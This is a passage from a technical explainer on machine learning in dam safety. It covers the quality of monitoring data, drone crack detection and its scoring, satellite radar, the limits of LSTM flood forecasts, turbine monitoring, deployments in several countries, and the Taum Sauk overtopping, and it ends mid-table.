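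Simulation is also weakest for water pressure and seepage, two measurements that engineers rely on heavily to detect internal erosion, one of the two leading causes of embankment dam failure. In the benchmark's short test, the only pure finite element entry to predict water pressure had an error of 5.19 m at PZCB2, compared with 0.3 to 1.58 m for the other entries. It also had the largest seepage error. If a model predicts pressure and seepage this poorly at a sound dam, its simulations of a leaking dam are doubtful training data.

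### What better records can fix

A second sensor beside the first can reveal that one of them has drifted or failed, and a third usually shows which one. Extra sensors do not help when they all have the same problem, such as the electrical interference at Campbell Scientific's dam or a shared logger with the wrong settings.

Engineers can also compare different kinds of instrument. Enel's engineers found that the joint gauge, PZCB2 and the pendulum in the rock were strongly correlated, so each could serve as a check on the others. However, all three follow the reservoir level, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, so two instruments can rise and fall together even when one has a moderate fault. Comparing their residuals is a stricter test because it removes most of the shared effect of the reservoir level.

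Hariri-Ardebili, Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Computing and Machine Learning in Dam Engineering*, propose making such checks while the technician is still at the instrument. Software would immediately compare a manual reading with its expected value, so the technician could repeat a suspicious reading before recording it. They suggest this for future research, along with using the many measurements at a dam to check its automatic readings. An immediate check should catch most large mistakes but few small ones, and a technician who knows the expected value may be tempted to record something close to it.

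Recalibration in the field compares an instrument with a trusted reference. The best-practice guide *Dam Safety Monitoring and Data Management* recommends periodic calibration along with cleaning, repair and replacement. Calibration corrects future readings, but past readings are harder to correct. If a technician finds that a piezometer reads 0.6 m too high, and the previous check was three years ago, the error may have grown by 0.2 m a year or appeared all at once last month. If it appeared all at once, spreading the correction evenly over the three years puts a false trend into the training data.

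An analyst can use a dated log of repairs, replacements and datum changes to find sudden shifts in the readings that these events may have caused. The Bureau of Reclamation requires its staff to retain monitoring records permanently and to have qualified people collect the data under established procedures. Logs omit events that nobody noticed, so some shifts may remain unexplained. EDF, for example, knew when workers had cleaned the drains but could not explain the later shift in PZCB3's readings in 2012.

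International guidance on these problems is recent. ICOLD's Bulletin 209 covers improving the quality and management of monitoring data, and its Bulletin 210 covers diagnostic analyses that identify patterns of behaviour in surveillance data and observations. The Canadian Dam Association invited comments on drafts of both until 15 December 2025, according to its *News from ICOLD*.

Shared datasets let researchers test their methods on more than one dam and check one another's results. The benchmark's organisers suggested that future exercises use other types of dam, possibly with more problems in the monitoring records. That would be a more realistic test than EDF's cleaned data, but it would still lack examples of damage unless owners released records from damaged dams. Owners have a reason to keep those records private because they could face legal claims.

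## Finding cracks and movement from images

Owners photograph a dam's surface to check the areas between instruments, using drones above the water and remotely operated vehicles below it. One survey can produce thousands of pictures, and researchers train neural networks to find the cracks. All 17 image studies that Nogara and Bolzon tabulate are of concrete dams, although most dam failures involve embankments.

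### How a network marks a crack

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Automatic Pixel-Level Crack Detection on Dam Surface Using Deep Convolutional Network*. They flew a drone 3 m from a hydropower dam on China's Jialing River and took 1,000 photographs. They cropped these into squares of 608 by 608 pixels that contained cracks, and flipped images to get more examples, for a total of 504. Three colleagues coloured in the crack pixels by hand, taking about 15 minutes per image.

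The network passes small grids of weights across the image, and training tunes each grid to respond to a local pattern, such as a thin dark line. The first half, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the image so that later layers cover a wider area, which helps distinguish a crack from a stain. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result to the original size. Shrinking blurs the position of thin lines, so extra links carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. The network outputs the probability that each pixel is part of a crack, and the most likely pixels form a map called a mask. Engineers call this method semantic segmentation.

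A classifier only detects whether a picture contains a crack, and an object detector draws a box around each crack. Both need less labelling than a network that traces the crack's shape.

The camera also limits what any network can detect. From 3 m away, with the lens Feng and colleagues used, each pixel covered about 0.7 mm of concrete, so a crack 0.3 mm wide would fill less than half a pixel.

### What the scores count

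Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and a person has labelled 100 of them as crack. The network marks 100 pixels, of which 80 are correct. It has therefore marked 20 pixels wrongly and missed 20 crack pixels. The usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 80\%$$

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{80}{80+20+20} = 67\%$$

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are crack, and recall is the share of crack pixels that the network marked. Intersection over union (IoU), an overlap score, counts both wrongly marked pixels and missed crack pixels as errors. Feng and colleagues reported 80.31% precision, 80.45% recall and 66.76% IoU. Accuracy, the share of all pixels classified correctly, is nearly useless here because so few pixels are crack. If 1% of pixels were crack, a network with these scores would be about 99.6% accurate, and a network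 that marked nothing would still be 99% accurate.

Pixel recall measures the share of crack pixels that a network marks, which can differ from the share of cracks it finds. Suppose an image shows one wide crack of 800 pixels and four hairline cracks of 50 pixels each. A network that marks all of the wide crack and none of the others has a pixel recall of 80%, but it has found only one of the five cracks. Another network with the same recall might mark 80% of the pixels in every crack, so that an inspector could find all five.

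Scores for whole defects can therefore differ greatly from scores for pixels. In *SAM3-LoRA*, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) calculated both on images of tunnel linings and concrete surfaces. Before they adapted a general-purpose model to the task, it found 57% of the defects in one dataset, but its pixel overlap was under 2%, presumably because it also marked much of the sound concrete. Counting defects across a whole survey is also difficult because overlapping photographs show the same crack more than once. Nogara and Bolzon describe a spillway study by Hong and colleagues, who merged the overlapping views in a 3D model and cut the average counting error from 9.5 defects to 1.75.

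Feng's test also used only images that contained a crack, so its precision does not reflect how often the network marks something in images of uncracked concrete, which covers most of the dam. Each original photograph divides into 54 squares of the size the network used, or 54,000 across the survey. If the network wrongly marked something in 1% of the uncracked squares, an inspector would have more than 500 false alarms to dismiss.

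Malaisree and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in a model that takes a written request, such as "crack". They had trained it only on requests for defects that were present in the image, and it marked the crack even when the request was "car". They had also calculated all ten of their scores on requests with something to find, so none of the scores showed the fault. They reduced the fault by adding requests for absent defects to the training data.

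The hand-drawn labels are also uncertain, because people disagree about where a crack's edge lies. *Distribution-aware Noisy-label Crack Segmentation* (2024) notes that researchers generally tolerate errors of 2 to 5 pixels in the edge's position. Its test widened the labelled crack by three pixels on each side, so a network could draw a 3-pixel crack 9 pixels wide without lowering its precision score. The review *What's Cracking?* (2022) warns that wider predictions can improve the scores while making the crack maps visibly worse.

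### One network, two recall figures

Chen and colleagues later prepared the same inspection images from the Jialing River dam differently, producing 1,577 labelled images. They describe their own network in *Quantify pixel-level detection of dam surface crack using deep learning* (2022). According to Nogara and Bolzon, Chen's team also tested Feng's network and an older design that Feng's team had used for comparison, the fully convolutional network (FCN).

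| Test | Network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Feng's network | 80.31% | 80.45% |
| Feng and colleagues | FCN | 72.57% | 71.53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Feng's network | 85.49% | 37.49% |
| Chen and colleagues | FCN | 79.65% | 65.34% |
| Chen and colleagues | Chen's network | 90.81% | 81.54% |

On photographs of the same dam, Feng's network missed about 20% of the crack pixels in the first test and 63% in the second. It marked much less in the second test, but what it marked was usually right, and its precision rose slightly. A stricter cutoff for marking a pixel would have this effect. Different cropping, different labels or less careful tuning could also have contributed, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's network than their own.

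The first test may have been too easy. Feng and colleagues flipped and cropped the images before shuffling them into training and test sets. If a test image had a mirrored copy, that copy had about an 80% chance of being in the training set. Neighbouring squares in the two sets could also show parts of the same crack. The test set was also small, with 50 squares covering at most about 9 m² of concrete.

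Nogara and Bolzon think the comparison confirms that attention mechanisms, which give more weight to the relevant parts of an image, help on complex surfaces. Chen's network, which had an attention mechanism, did best. But Feng's network had higher recall than the FCN in one test and much lower recall in the other, so how the data are prepared may matter as much as the network's design. An owner told that a network has 80% recall needs to know which images, labels and cutoff produced that figure.

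### Moving to another dam

Domain shift, a difference between the training data and the data the network is used on, is a larger version of the same problem. Another dam may have rougher concrete, moss, water stains or different lighting. Feng's team also got a 67% overlap on road cracks, but only after retraining the network on 620 road images. This is evidence that the design suits other surfaces, but not that a network trained on one surface will work on another without retraining.

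Xu and colleagues tested a crack detector on real images from a target dam. When they trained it only on public images of cracks in roads and other concrete, its average precision was 24.7%. (This score summarises what share of its detections are correct as its cutoff is lowered to find more cracks, and 100% is perfect.) The score rose to 53.9% when they added synthetic images made for that dam to the training data. They rendered some of these from a virtual 3D model and made others by inserting cracks into photographs of real dam surfaces.

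The gain is large, although part of it may come from having more training images. The result is still far from perfect, and an owner would have to repeat the work for each dam. Tests on other structures also gave imperfect results. *CrackSegFlow* (2026) tuned its synthetic images to resemble the cracks in each target dataset, but most scores were still much lower when training and testing used different datasets than when they used the same one. In *CERBERUS* (2025), a study of crack detection in buildings, a model trained only on synthetic images missed one crack completely, and a model trained on both real and synthetic images mistook graffiti for a crack.

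Some networks do transfer well on tasks much easier than tracing cracks, such as sorting images. Zhang and Bao trained a classifier on general concrete cracks, and it correctly sorted 98.39% of drone images of a dam spillway into cracked and uncracked. That accuracy depends on how many of the images were cracked, because a classifier that labelled every image uncracked would also score well if cracks were rare.

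Most researchers test their models on images from the same collection they trained them on. Nogara and Bolzon found almost no systematic tests across independent dams or inspection campaigns. Public data could help, but *DamSegment* (2025), which offers up to 2,000 labelled images for each of three tasks, covers only one concrete dam.

### Under water

Murky water, uneven light and motion blur make underwater cracks harder to see, and there are fewer images to train on. Zhu and colleagues started with 250 underwater images taken from video and reported 90.75% accuracy in sorting cracks into six shapes. Shi and colleagues used sonar, which works where cameras don't, but tested their method on only 20 images from one dam. Even if a method made no errors on 20 independent images, its true failure rate could still be about 14%.

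Li and colleagues used 855 labelled underwater images and reported a mean overlap of 0.892. That mean includes the background, which is easy to get right. If the background overlap was 0.995, the overlap for cracks was about 0.79. Kang and colleagues collected a broader set of 2,194 images from several dams. They also demonstrated their system on artificial damage in a pool but published no detection figures for it. These results don't establish how well a network would work on the upstream face of another dam, where an undetected crack may let in water under pressure.

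### Measuring movement by satellite radar

Photographs show the surface, but a dam can move without cracking. Radar satellites can measure some of this movement from several hundred kilometres away, by day or night and through cloud. The satellite sends out microwaves and records the returning wave, including its phase, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle. If the dam has moved closer or further away by $\Delta r$ since an earlier pass, the phase changes by

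$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi}{\lambda}\,\Delta r$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of about 56 mm, so a movement of 1 mm shifts the phase by 13 degrees. The technique is called radar interferometry, or InSAR. Water vapour in the air also delays the signal and can imitate movement of a centimetre or more, so analysts combine dozens of passes to find trends of a few millimetres a year.

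One Sentinel-1 satellite repeats the same track every 12 days, and two together can do so every 6 days. The 12-day interval is close to the week and a half between manual readings at the EDF dam, but both intervals are much too long to catch a failure that develops in hours. The radar's wavelength is 56 mm, and its phase repeats with every half wavelength (28 mm) of movement towards or away from the satellite. A movement of 30 mm between passes therefore gives the same phase as one of 2 mm, and analysts need neighbouring points or other evidence to tell them apart.

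The radar measures only the part of a movement that lies along its line of sight. For a satellite looking down at 40 degrees from the vertical, 10 mm of settlement changes the distance by 7.7 mm. A horizontal movement of 10 mm directly towards or away from the satellite's track changes it by 6.4 mm, and one along the flight direction does not change it. These satellites fly roughly north-south, so they miss most of the downstream movement of a dam on a river that runs north or south. Combining passes from both sides of the dam separates vertical from east-west movement but adds little about north-south movement.

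Concrete, rock and metal return a steady radar signal, but growing grass changes the signal between passes and can leave an embankment with few usable points. Steep faces may lie in radar shadow. Internal erosion can open a path deep inside an embankment well before the crest or slope sinks, so a radar record that shows no movement does not rule it out. When radar records movement, engineers need a behaviour model to subtract the effects of water level and season. Researchers have searched old radar images for warning signs of the 2019 collapse of the Brumadinho tailings dam in Brazil.

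### Inspection programmes in Russia and India

RusHydro, Russia's largest hydropower company, uses drones at its Sayano-Shushenskaya, Novosibirsk and Ust-Srednekanskaya plants, according to CNews' *«РусГидро» при помощи ИИ и дронов повысило эффективность мониторинга состояния гидротехнических сооружений* (May 2026). A half-hour flight yields thousands of photographs, which software assembles into a 3D model. Neural networks then mark defects on the model and rank them by danger. Staff can compare the model with older ones to look for erosion and other changes.

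The company says that processing an hour of drone footage used to take about 110 hours of manual work and now takes 28. It also claims a 90% improvement in monitoring quality, but the article does not explain what that percentage measures and gives no recall or false-alarm rate. Processing may be faster because staff no longer examine pictures in which the networks marked nothing, in which case they would not see the cracks the networks missed. RusHydro's specialists still carry out their ordinary visual inspections, which the drones supplement.

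India's programme is at an earlier stage. Hindustan Times reported in June 2026 that the Central Water and Power Research Station in Pune was preparing to use drones, AI and satellite images to help assess the country's more than 6,000 dams. One drone survey of a large dam can produce nearly three terabytes of data, and officials were still deciding where to store and process it. They also plan to use radar data from NISAR, a joint US-Indian satellite, to look for small deformations and tilts. NISAR's longer wavelengths work better over vegetation, but it has the same limits on viewing direction.

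### Judging the crack

A correct mask shows that the surface has a crack and where it is. An engineer still has to find out whether the crack is old, whether it is growing, how deep it goes and whether it affects the dam's stability.

Old photographs and inspection reports are the best evidence of a crack's age. Lime deposits along a crack suggest that water has been passing through it for some time, but they do not show when it formed. Without earlier pictures for comparison, a drone's first survey may list hundreds of old cracks as new.

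Crack growth is hard to measure from images because software must align pictures taken from different positions, recognise the same crack in each and separate new growth from what was there before (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-View and Cross-Time Tracking of Crack Evolution in Concrete*). Their system could roughly match cracks between views but was less successful at locating growth precisely, because the network missed faint early cracks and small alignment errors shifted the masks. If a network misses the last 20 cm of a crack one year and finds it the next, a simple comparison will wrongly show 20 cm of growth.

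Errors in measuring crack width can also make an unchanged crack appear to move. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, errors in average crack width ranged from −33% to +59%. At those extremes, an unchanged 1 mm crack could measure 0.67 mm at one inspection and 1.59 mm at the next. Chen and colleagues report errors below 4%, but an engineer worried about a particular crack would do better to fix a gauge across it.

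An ordinary photograph contains almost no information about how deep a crack goes. To find the depth, engineers can drill a core or use ultrasonic testing, which sends sound pulses through the concrete. Infrared cameras can reveal some hidden damage near the surface. For example, Pozzer and colleagues trained a network to find delamination, where layers of concrete have separated, in thermal images of a badly deteriorated dam.

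A crack's structural importance depends on the failure mode it could contribute to. A network might give the same label to two cracks that are each half a millimetre wide. One could be a shallow shrinkage crack on the downstream face, and the other could run along a horizontal joint on the upstream face, where it could let in reservoir water and make sliding more likely. To judge that risk, an engineer would check the drawings, the uplift readings and the drains, and calculate whether the dam would remain stable if the crack ran further into the concrete.

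## Forecasting inflow, operating gates and watching turbines

Engineers usually have weeks to investigate a crack, but in a flood an operator may have only hours to decide how much water to release, and that decision depends on the inflow forecast. If the forecast is too low, the operator may open the gates too late. The reservoir may then overtop the dam, or the operator may have to make a sudden, large release onto people downstream. If the forecast is too high, the operator may flood those people to make room for water that does not arrive.

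### What a forecast error does to the water level

When inflow and outflow differ, the reservoir level changes by

$$\Delta h = \frac{(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows, $\Delta t$ is the time and $A$ is the reservoir's surface area.

Suppose an operator sets the gates to release exactly the forecast inflow, which should keep the level constant. The river then brings 500 cubic metres a second more than forecast for six hours. This adds 500 × 21,600 = 10.8 million cubic metres of water. If the reservoir covers 10 km², it rises by 1.08 m. The same error would raise a 2 km² reservoir by 5.4 m and a 100 km² reservoir by only 11 cm. (The true rise is slightly smaller, because most reservoirs widen as they fill.)

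If the 10 km² reservoir started 1 m below the crest, water would run over the dam after about five and a half hours. An operator who noticed the error after two hours could stop the rise at 36 cm by releasing another 500 cubic metres a second, but the river below the dam would rise suddenly. With a correct forecast a day ahead, the operator could have made room for the whole volume by releasing an extra 125 cubic metres a second for 24 hours. If the operator had done this because of a false forecast, the owner would have lost about a metre of stored water.

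Forecasts can also err in the same direction for years. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) cites evidence that Brazil's official inflow forecasts, made 1 to 24 months ahead, ran too high over 14 years. The paper is about electricity supply, where overestimating inflow can leave too little water in storage. In a flood, forecasts that are consistently too low would be more dangerous for the dam.

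### How an LSTM turns rain into river flow

Much of the recent research on machine-learning river forecasts uses the LSTM, the recurrent network that some engineers also use to predict dam displacement. A typical version predicts the flow at one point on a river on a given day. Its inputs are daily rain, temperature and other weather for the year ending that day, and fixed facts about the catchment (the land that drains to that point), such as its area, slope and soil.

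For one of the network's stored numbers, called a cell state and written $c$, the daily update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of yesterday's value to keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the day's new information $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass on. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the outputs:

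$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_k w_k h_{k,t}$$

Without any programmed rules about snow, an LSTM might learn a cell state that grows through a cold winter and shrinks in spring, much as a snowpack does. Conventional hydrological models also update stores of water day by day, but an LSTM's cell states have no physical units, so the network is not constrained to account for all the rain.

Researchers usually train one network on hundreds of catchments, so data from a flood on one river can improve predictions for another. This could help owners of new reservoirs. *HydroDCM* (2025) notes that deep learning models trained on a single reservoir do much worse when that reservoir has few records, and that relatively few studies test models on reservoirs missing from the training data.

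### Evidence for and against LSTMs in extreme floods

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) provide the strongest favourable evidence in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. Using data from 498 catchments in the United States, they trained their models only on years in which the river's highest flow was no larger than a five-year flood (one with a 1-in-5 chance of being reached or exceeded in any year), then tested them on years with larger floods.

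They compared four models: an ordinary LSTM; a version that has to conserve water; the Sacramento model, which moves water between a few simplified stores; and the US National Water Model, which simulates physical processes. The table shows median results for the years with larger floods. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow.

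| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |

The LSTM predicted the annual peaks better than the Sacramento model at every level of rarity. The National Water Model did slightly better for floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels, but its developers had calibrated it on data that included large floods. Frame and colleagues concluded that the common fear about data-driven models in extreme events was wrong. Still, all four models underestimated the highest flows, and for a dam, underestimating a flood is more dangerous than overestimating it.

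Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found a more basic problem. Each output $h_k$ in the formula above always lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow can never exceed

$$b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

however much rain falls. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 cell states, on 196 Swiss catchments. The average ceiling was 73 mm a day, meaning a layer of water 73 mm deep over the whole catchment. The training data contained a flood of 183 mm a day, so the networks could not even reproduce the largest flood they had been trained on. For a catchment of 100 km², the two figures correspond to about 84 and 212 cubic metres a second.

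In practice, the limit was even lower. The researchers replaced the recorded rain on 201 very wet days in 25 catchments with storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm a day, and feeding them 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not raise it. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow was only 6% higher. Hydrologists normally expect a larger share of the rain to run off in a bigger storm, because more of the ground is already saturated.

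The limits of the tanh function explain only part of this. In most of the one-day storms, the input gate blocked the extra rain from entering the cell states, or the forget gate discarded most of what they held. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 mm, so they had little influence on training. A network with 256 cell states, trained on Swiss and American rivers, reached 110 mm a day, but its training data contained a flood of 299 mm. Penalising large errors more heavily during training raised the highest of three storm predictions only from 60 to 63 mm.

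These findings are compatible with the American test. Frame and colleagues chose floods that were rare for each river, but a 100-year flood on a dry river may be no larger, in millimetres a day, than an ordinary flow on a wet river elsewhere in the training data. The Swiss experiment pushed the networks towards the highest flow they could produce for any river. It also used invented storms, so nobody knows what the real flows would have been. When given the recorded rain for the same 201 days, the LSTMs were slightly more accurate than the alternative model.

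That alternative was a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks stores of water. It had no fixed ceiling, and its predictions rose roughly in proportion to the rain. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of hybrid hydrological models* (Acuna Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) found that hybrids had slightly smaller errors than LSTMs in the most extreme floods and could produce higher peaks. But *Community HydroAgent* (2026), which describes an AI agent that follows human forecasters' working rules, notes that both kinds of model underestimated the largest flows in a similar stress test, and it treats floods beyond the record as an open problem.

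Before putting an LSTM into service, an owner can use its weights to calculate the highest flow it can predict. If that limit is below the dam's design flood, the model cannot forecast the event for which engineers sized the spillway. A limit above the design flood doesn't guarantee that it can, because the model's predictions may never get close to the limit, so the owner should also run it on extreme storms and check what it predicts.

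### Recent results

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *HydroTuring*, using publicly released weights from the family of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. They added 526 mm of extreme rain to a simulated catchment whose soil could hold only 320 mm. The model, an LSTM, turned only 35 mm (about 7%) of the added rain into runoff, while a simple model that conserves water exactly turned 56% to 100% of it into runoff. The LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. Li and colleagues had to estimate some of its usual inputs and treat the catchment as an average one, so the results do not describe the full operational system. Conventional models also failed often, passing 76% of their tests compared with 74% for the AI-based models.

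Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models*, tested hourly predictions, which matter because a daily average can hide a short peak. For floods above the 100-year level, an LSTM had a median error of 59.4% in the size of the peak and 5.5 hours in its timing. Their own hybrid model reduced these errors to roughly 39% and 3 hours, but the two models used different rainfall data, which may account for some of the difference. Even with the hybrid, the typical error for a flood peaking at 1,000 cubic metres a second would be about 390, not far below the error in the storage example.

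Climate change also forces models to extrapolate. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained models on 918 Central European catchments using data from 1960 to 1990, then tested them on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The LSTM's NSE fell by 0.04 to 0.05 and the hybrid's by at most 0.03. The LSTM was still the most accurate overall, with a median NSE of at least 0.74, but it overstated how much high flows had declined. An owner who chose the LSTM for its average accuracy might therefore get forecasts that are too low at high flows, which matter most for safety.

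Real forecasting is also harder than most of these tests, because the models were given estimates of the weather that actually occurred, while an operator has only a weather forecast. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, address this difference with a global model built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They trained an LSTM on 40 years of reconstructed weather, then adjusted it using four years of actual forecasts to account for their typical errors. This worked better than training on the forecasts alone or mixing the two sources. On rivers tested from 2021 to 2024, the median NSE was 0.53. The model predicts daily flows up to ten days ahead, which can help an operator plan an early release but is too coarse for timing a gate movement to the hour.

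### Who decides to move the gate

The time available to catch a bad forecast depends partly on whether the model informs an operator, recommends a release or moves the gate itself.

When a model only provides a forecast, the operator decides what to do. The operator can calculate the actual inflow over the past few hours from the measured release and the change in reservoir level, then compare it with the forecast for those hours. In the earlier example, the 10 km² reservoir would rise 18 cm in the first hour, which a working level gauge should show. The operator can also check upstream river gauges, rain radar and a second model. There may be hours or days for these checks.

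Operators on a river with several dams can also watch upstream releases. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) estimates that water on the lower Columbia River takes 10 hours to reach John Day Dam from the dam above it, another 3 to reach The Dalles and 4 more to reach Bonneville. Forecast errors at these three dams tended to be larger when the dam upstream released more. A fixed error margin based on ordinary days could therefore be too narrow in a flood.

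A model might recommend opening two gates by 50 cm at 14:00. To check this, the operator needs to see the inflow forecast behind it and know whether the gates are working, how fast the river below may safely rise and whether anyone is on the riverbank. If warning people downstream takes two hours and preparing the gates takes another half hour, the operator must decide by 11:30. A recommendation that arrives at 08:00 leaves three and a half hours for checking, while one that arrives at 11:25 leaves five minutes. Time pressure makes the operator more likely to accept the model's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias.

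When software moves the gate, nobody reviews each movement beforehand, so engineers have to test the system in advance with simulated floods and failed sensors. They also have to set limits that the model cannot change, such as a maximum opening speed or a requirement that two independent level sensors agree. During operation, a person can only watch the gate and override the software, perhaps within minutes.

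Automatic control can still be safer than waiting for a person at hydropower plants with very little storage. If turbines carrying 500 cubic metres a second suddenly stop, and the pool behind the dam covers only 0.5 km², the water rises a metre in 17 minutes. An operator at home may not arrive in time. But automatic gates can fail to open, as they did at Norway's Braskereidfoss plant in 2023, so a plant that relies on them needs an independent alarm and another way to release water.

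A conventional controller can automate a gate without machine learning by opening it when the water passes a set level, and engineers can test that rule over the full range of levels. If an LSTM forecast controlled the gate instead, the upper limit on its predictions could keep the gate from opening far enough in an extreme flood. The measured water level should therefore be able to override the forecast.

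### Learning how a healthy turbine runs

A condition-monitoring model for a turbine works much like a behaviour model for a dam. It learns from past operation what the vibration or bearing temperature should be at a given power output, water level and cooling-water temperature. For example, a bearing might normally run at 62 °C at full power in summer, with a fixed alarm set at 75 °C. If the bearing reaches 68 °C under the same conditions, the alarm does not sound, but the residual of 6 °C can prompt a technician to check the oil and the cooling system before the bearing fails.

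Vibration also varies with load. At partial power, water leaving some turbines swirls strongly and can make a healthy machine shake more than it does at full power. A single vibration limit high enough to allow for this may miss a fault at full power, whereas a model can predict a different value for each load. The frequency of the vibration also helps identify its cause. An unbalanced rotor shakes the shaft once per turn, which is 2.5 times a second at 150 turns a minute. Other faults produce different frequencies.

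As with dam instruments, training the model on data from a worn bearing or refitting it regularly can hide wear. Engineers also need to retrain the model after a major repair.

A turbine fault can endanger the whole plant because turbines also carry water past the dam. When one shuts down in a flood, the spillway has to carry the water that turbine was passing. A violent failure can also flood the powerhouse and cut the electricity that drives the gates, as happened at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya plant in 2009. False alarms are risky too, because a monitoring system that automatically shuts down a healthy turbine during a flood reduces the plant's capacity to release water.

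### Current deployments

Public accounts of current systems mostly describe models that provide information or recommendations. None of the accounts discussed here describes machine learning controlling the spillway gates. Most of the claims come from the companies and agencies involved.

The American company Upstream Tech sells river forecasts under the name HydroForecast. It told NS Energy that utilities, government agencies and others in 15 countries use them. One unnamed utility reportedly lowered its reservoir before a season of heavy snowmelt and avoided spilling water. This is a plausible use of a seasonal forecast, but one success chosen by the seller isn't enough to judge how often the forecasts are wrong or whether the utility's older methods would have given the same warning.

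Di-Hydro, a three-year project funded by the EU, ended in September 2026. Docter-Loeb, writing in the EU's magazine *Horizon*, describes its digital twin, a computer model of a plant that receives data from the real one. Operators can use it to compare ways of running the plant before choosing one. The researchers also built wireless sensors that record vibration, pressure, temperature and sound from the machinery, and they tested their tools at sites including plants in Greece, Italy and Serbia. Alkiviadis Tromaras, who led the project, says the tools help operators make better-informed decisions, and the stated aim is not to replace staff. He also says tests produced more efficient decisions, but the article gives no figures for this and no error rates for the forecasts or fault warnings.

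South Korea's system also recommends responses. According to OECD's *AI-Based Dam Safety Management System Deployed Across South Korea* (2026), the government completed it at 37 national dams in April 2026. It combines live monitoring, drones and data analysis to detect anomalies. A Korean headline in the entry reports that inspections now take 10 days instead of 100. The entry does not state who must approve a recommendation or how quickly. It is also a weak source, because AI software wrote the summary from press reports and labelled the launch an "AI incident" although no harm had occurred.

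India's state-run NHPC is working with the National Remote Sensing Centre to monitor 26 hydropower stations and projects by satellite. The Financial Express article *Flood alerts, failure forecasts, smarter dams* reports that the partners are ranking glacial lakes by risk and developing an early-warning method. NHPC has also sought online vibration monitoring for stations such as Salal. The company says its AI-driven warning system strengthens dam safety, but the article gives no results and does not mention who checks a warning before staff act on it.

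The work on glacial lakes addresses a flood that an ordinary rainfall-runoff model would miss. When the ice or loose rock holding back a lake gives way, a large flood can reach a dam on a dry day. An LSTM given only weather and fixed catchment data has no data on the lake emptying, so operators need satellite images, lake-level sensors or upstream river gauges to give them time to open the gates.

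## Accidents in which wrong readings or automatic controls went unchecked

Investigators are not known to have blamed any dam accident on a machine-learning prediction. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on dam safety, but it concerns the launch of South Korea's system, not an accident. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the models are safe, because dams rarely fail, few owners are known to base urgent decisions on such models, and an investigator would need a model's past outputs to tell whether it contributed.

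The accidents below are therefore analogies. Three involve older instruments and controls. The fourth is a collapse that researchers "predicted" from satellite data after it had happened.

### Taum Sauk: pumps controlled by displaced sensors

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant in Missouri. At night its pumps fill a reservoir on a mountaintop, and by day the water runs back down through the turbines. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so only stopping the pumps could prevent overfilling. A ring of rockfill topped by a 3 m concrete wall held the water. The rockfill had settled unevenly, leaving one section of the wall lower than the rest. The heights given below are measured from the top of that section.

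In 2004, AmerenUE lined its leaking upper reservoir at Taum Sauk with a plastic membrane and replaced the water level sensors. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that AmerenUE did not want to pierce the membrane with anchor bolts. It therefore hung the pipe holding the new sensors from cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the slope. Fasteners failed, the pipe bowed sideways, and the sensors inside it rose. A pressure sensor measures the depth of water above it, so a raised sensor reads too low. By 14 December 2005, the readings were about 1.2 m too low, according to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006).

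Two backup probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps if water reached the probes. In November 2004 they were 30 cm and 24 cm below the low point of the wall's top. Two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, one of them stopped a pump although the level sensors indicated that the water was well below it. To prevent false stops, a contractor added a 60-second delay and later changed the program so that both probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop. Somebody also raised the probes to about 12 cm and 21 cm above the low point. The state utility regulator concluded that a plant manager and the contractor had raised them a year before the collapse, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*.

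On the morning of 14 December, the water reached the low point at about 04:55. At 05:15 an operator at another plant stopped the last pump by hand, slightly before its automatic limit. The display showed the water 1 m below the low point, but it was actually about 20 cm above it. The overflow washed away rockfill at the foot of the wall, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a house in the state park below and injured the family of five who lived there, but Courthouse News reports that nobody died.

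There were several earlier chances to catch the problem:

| Date | Warning sign | Check that could have prevented the overflow |
|---|---|---|
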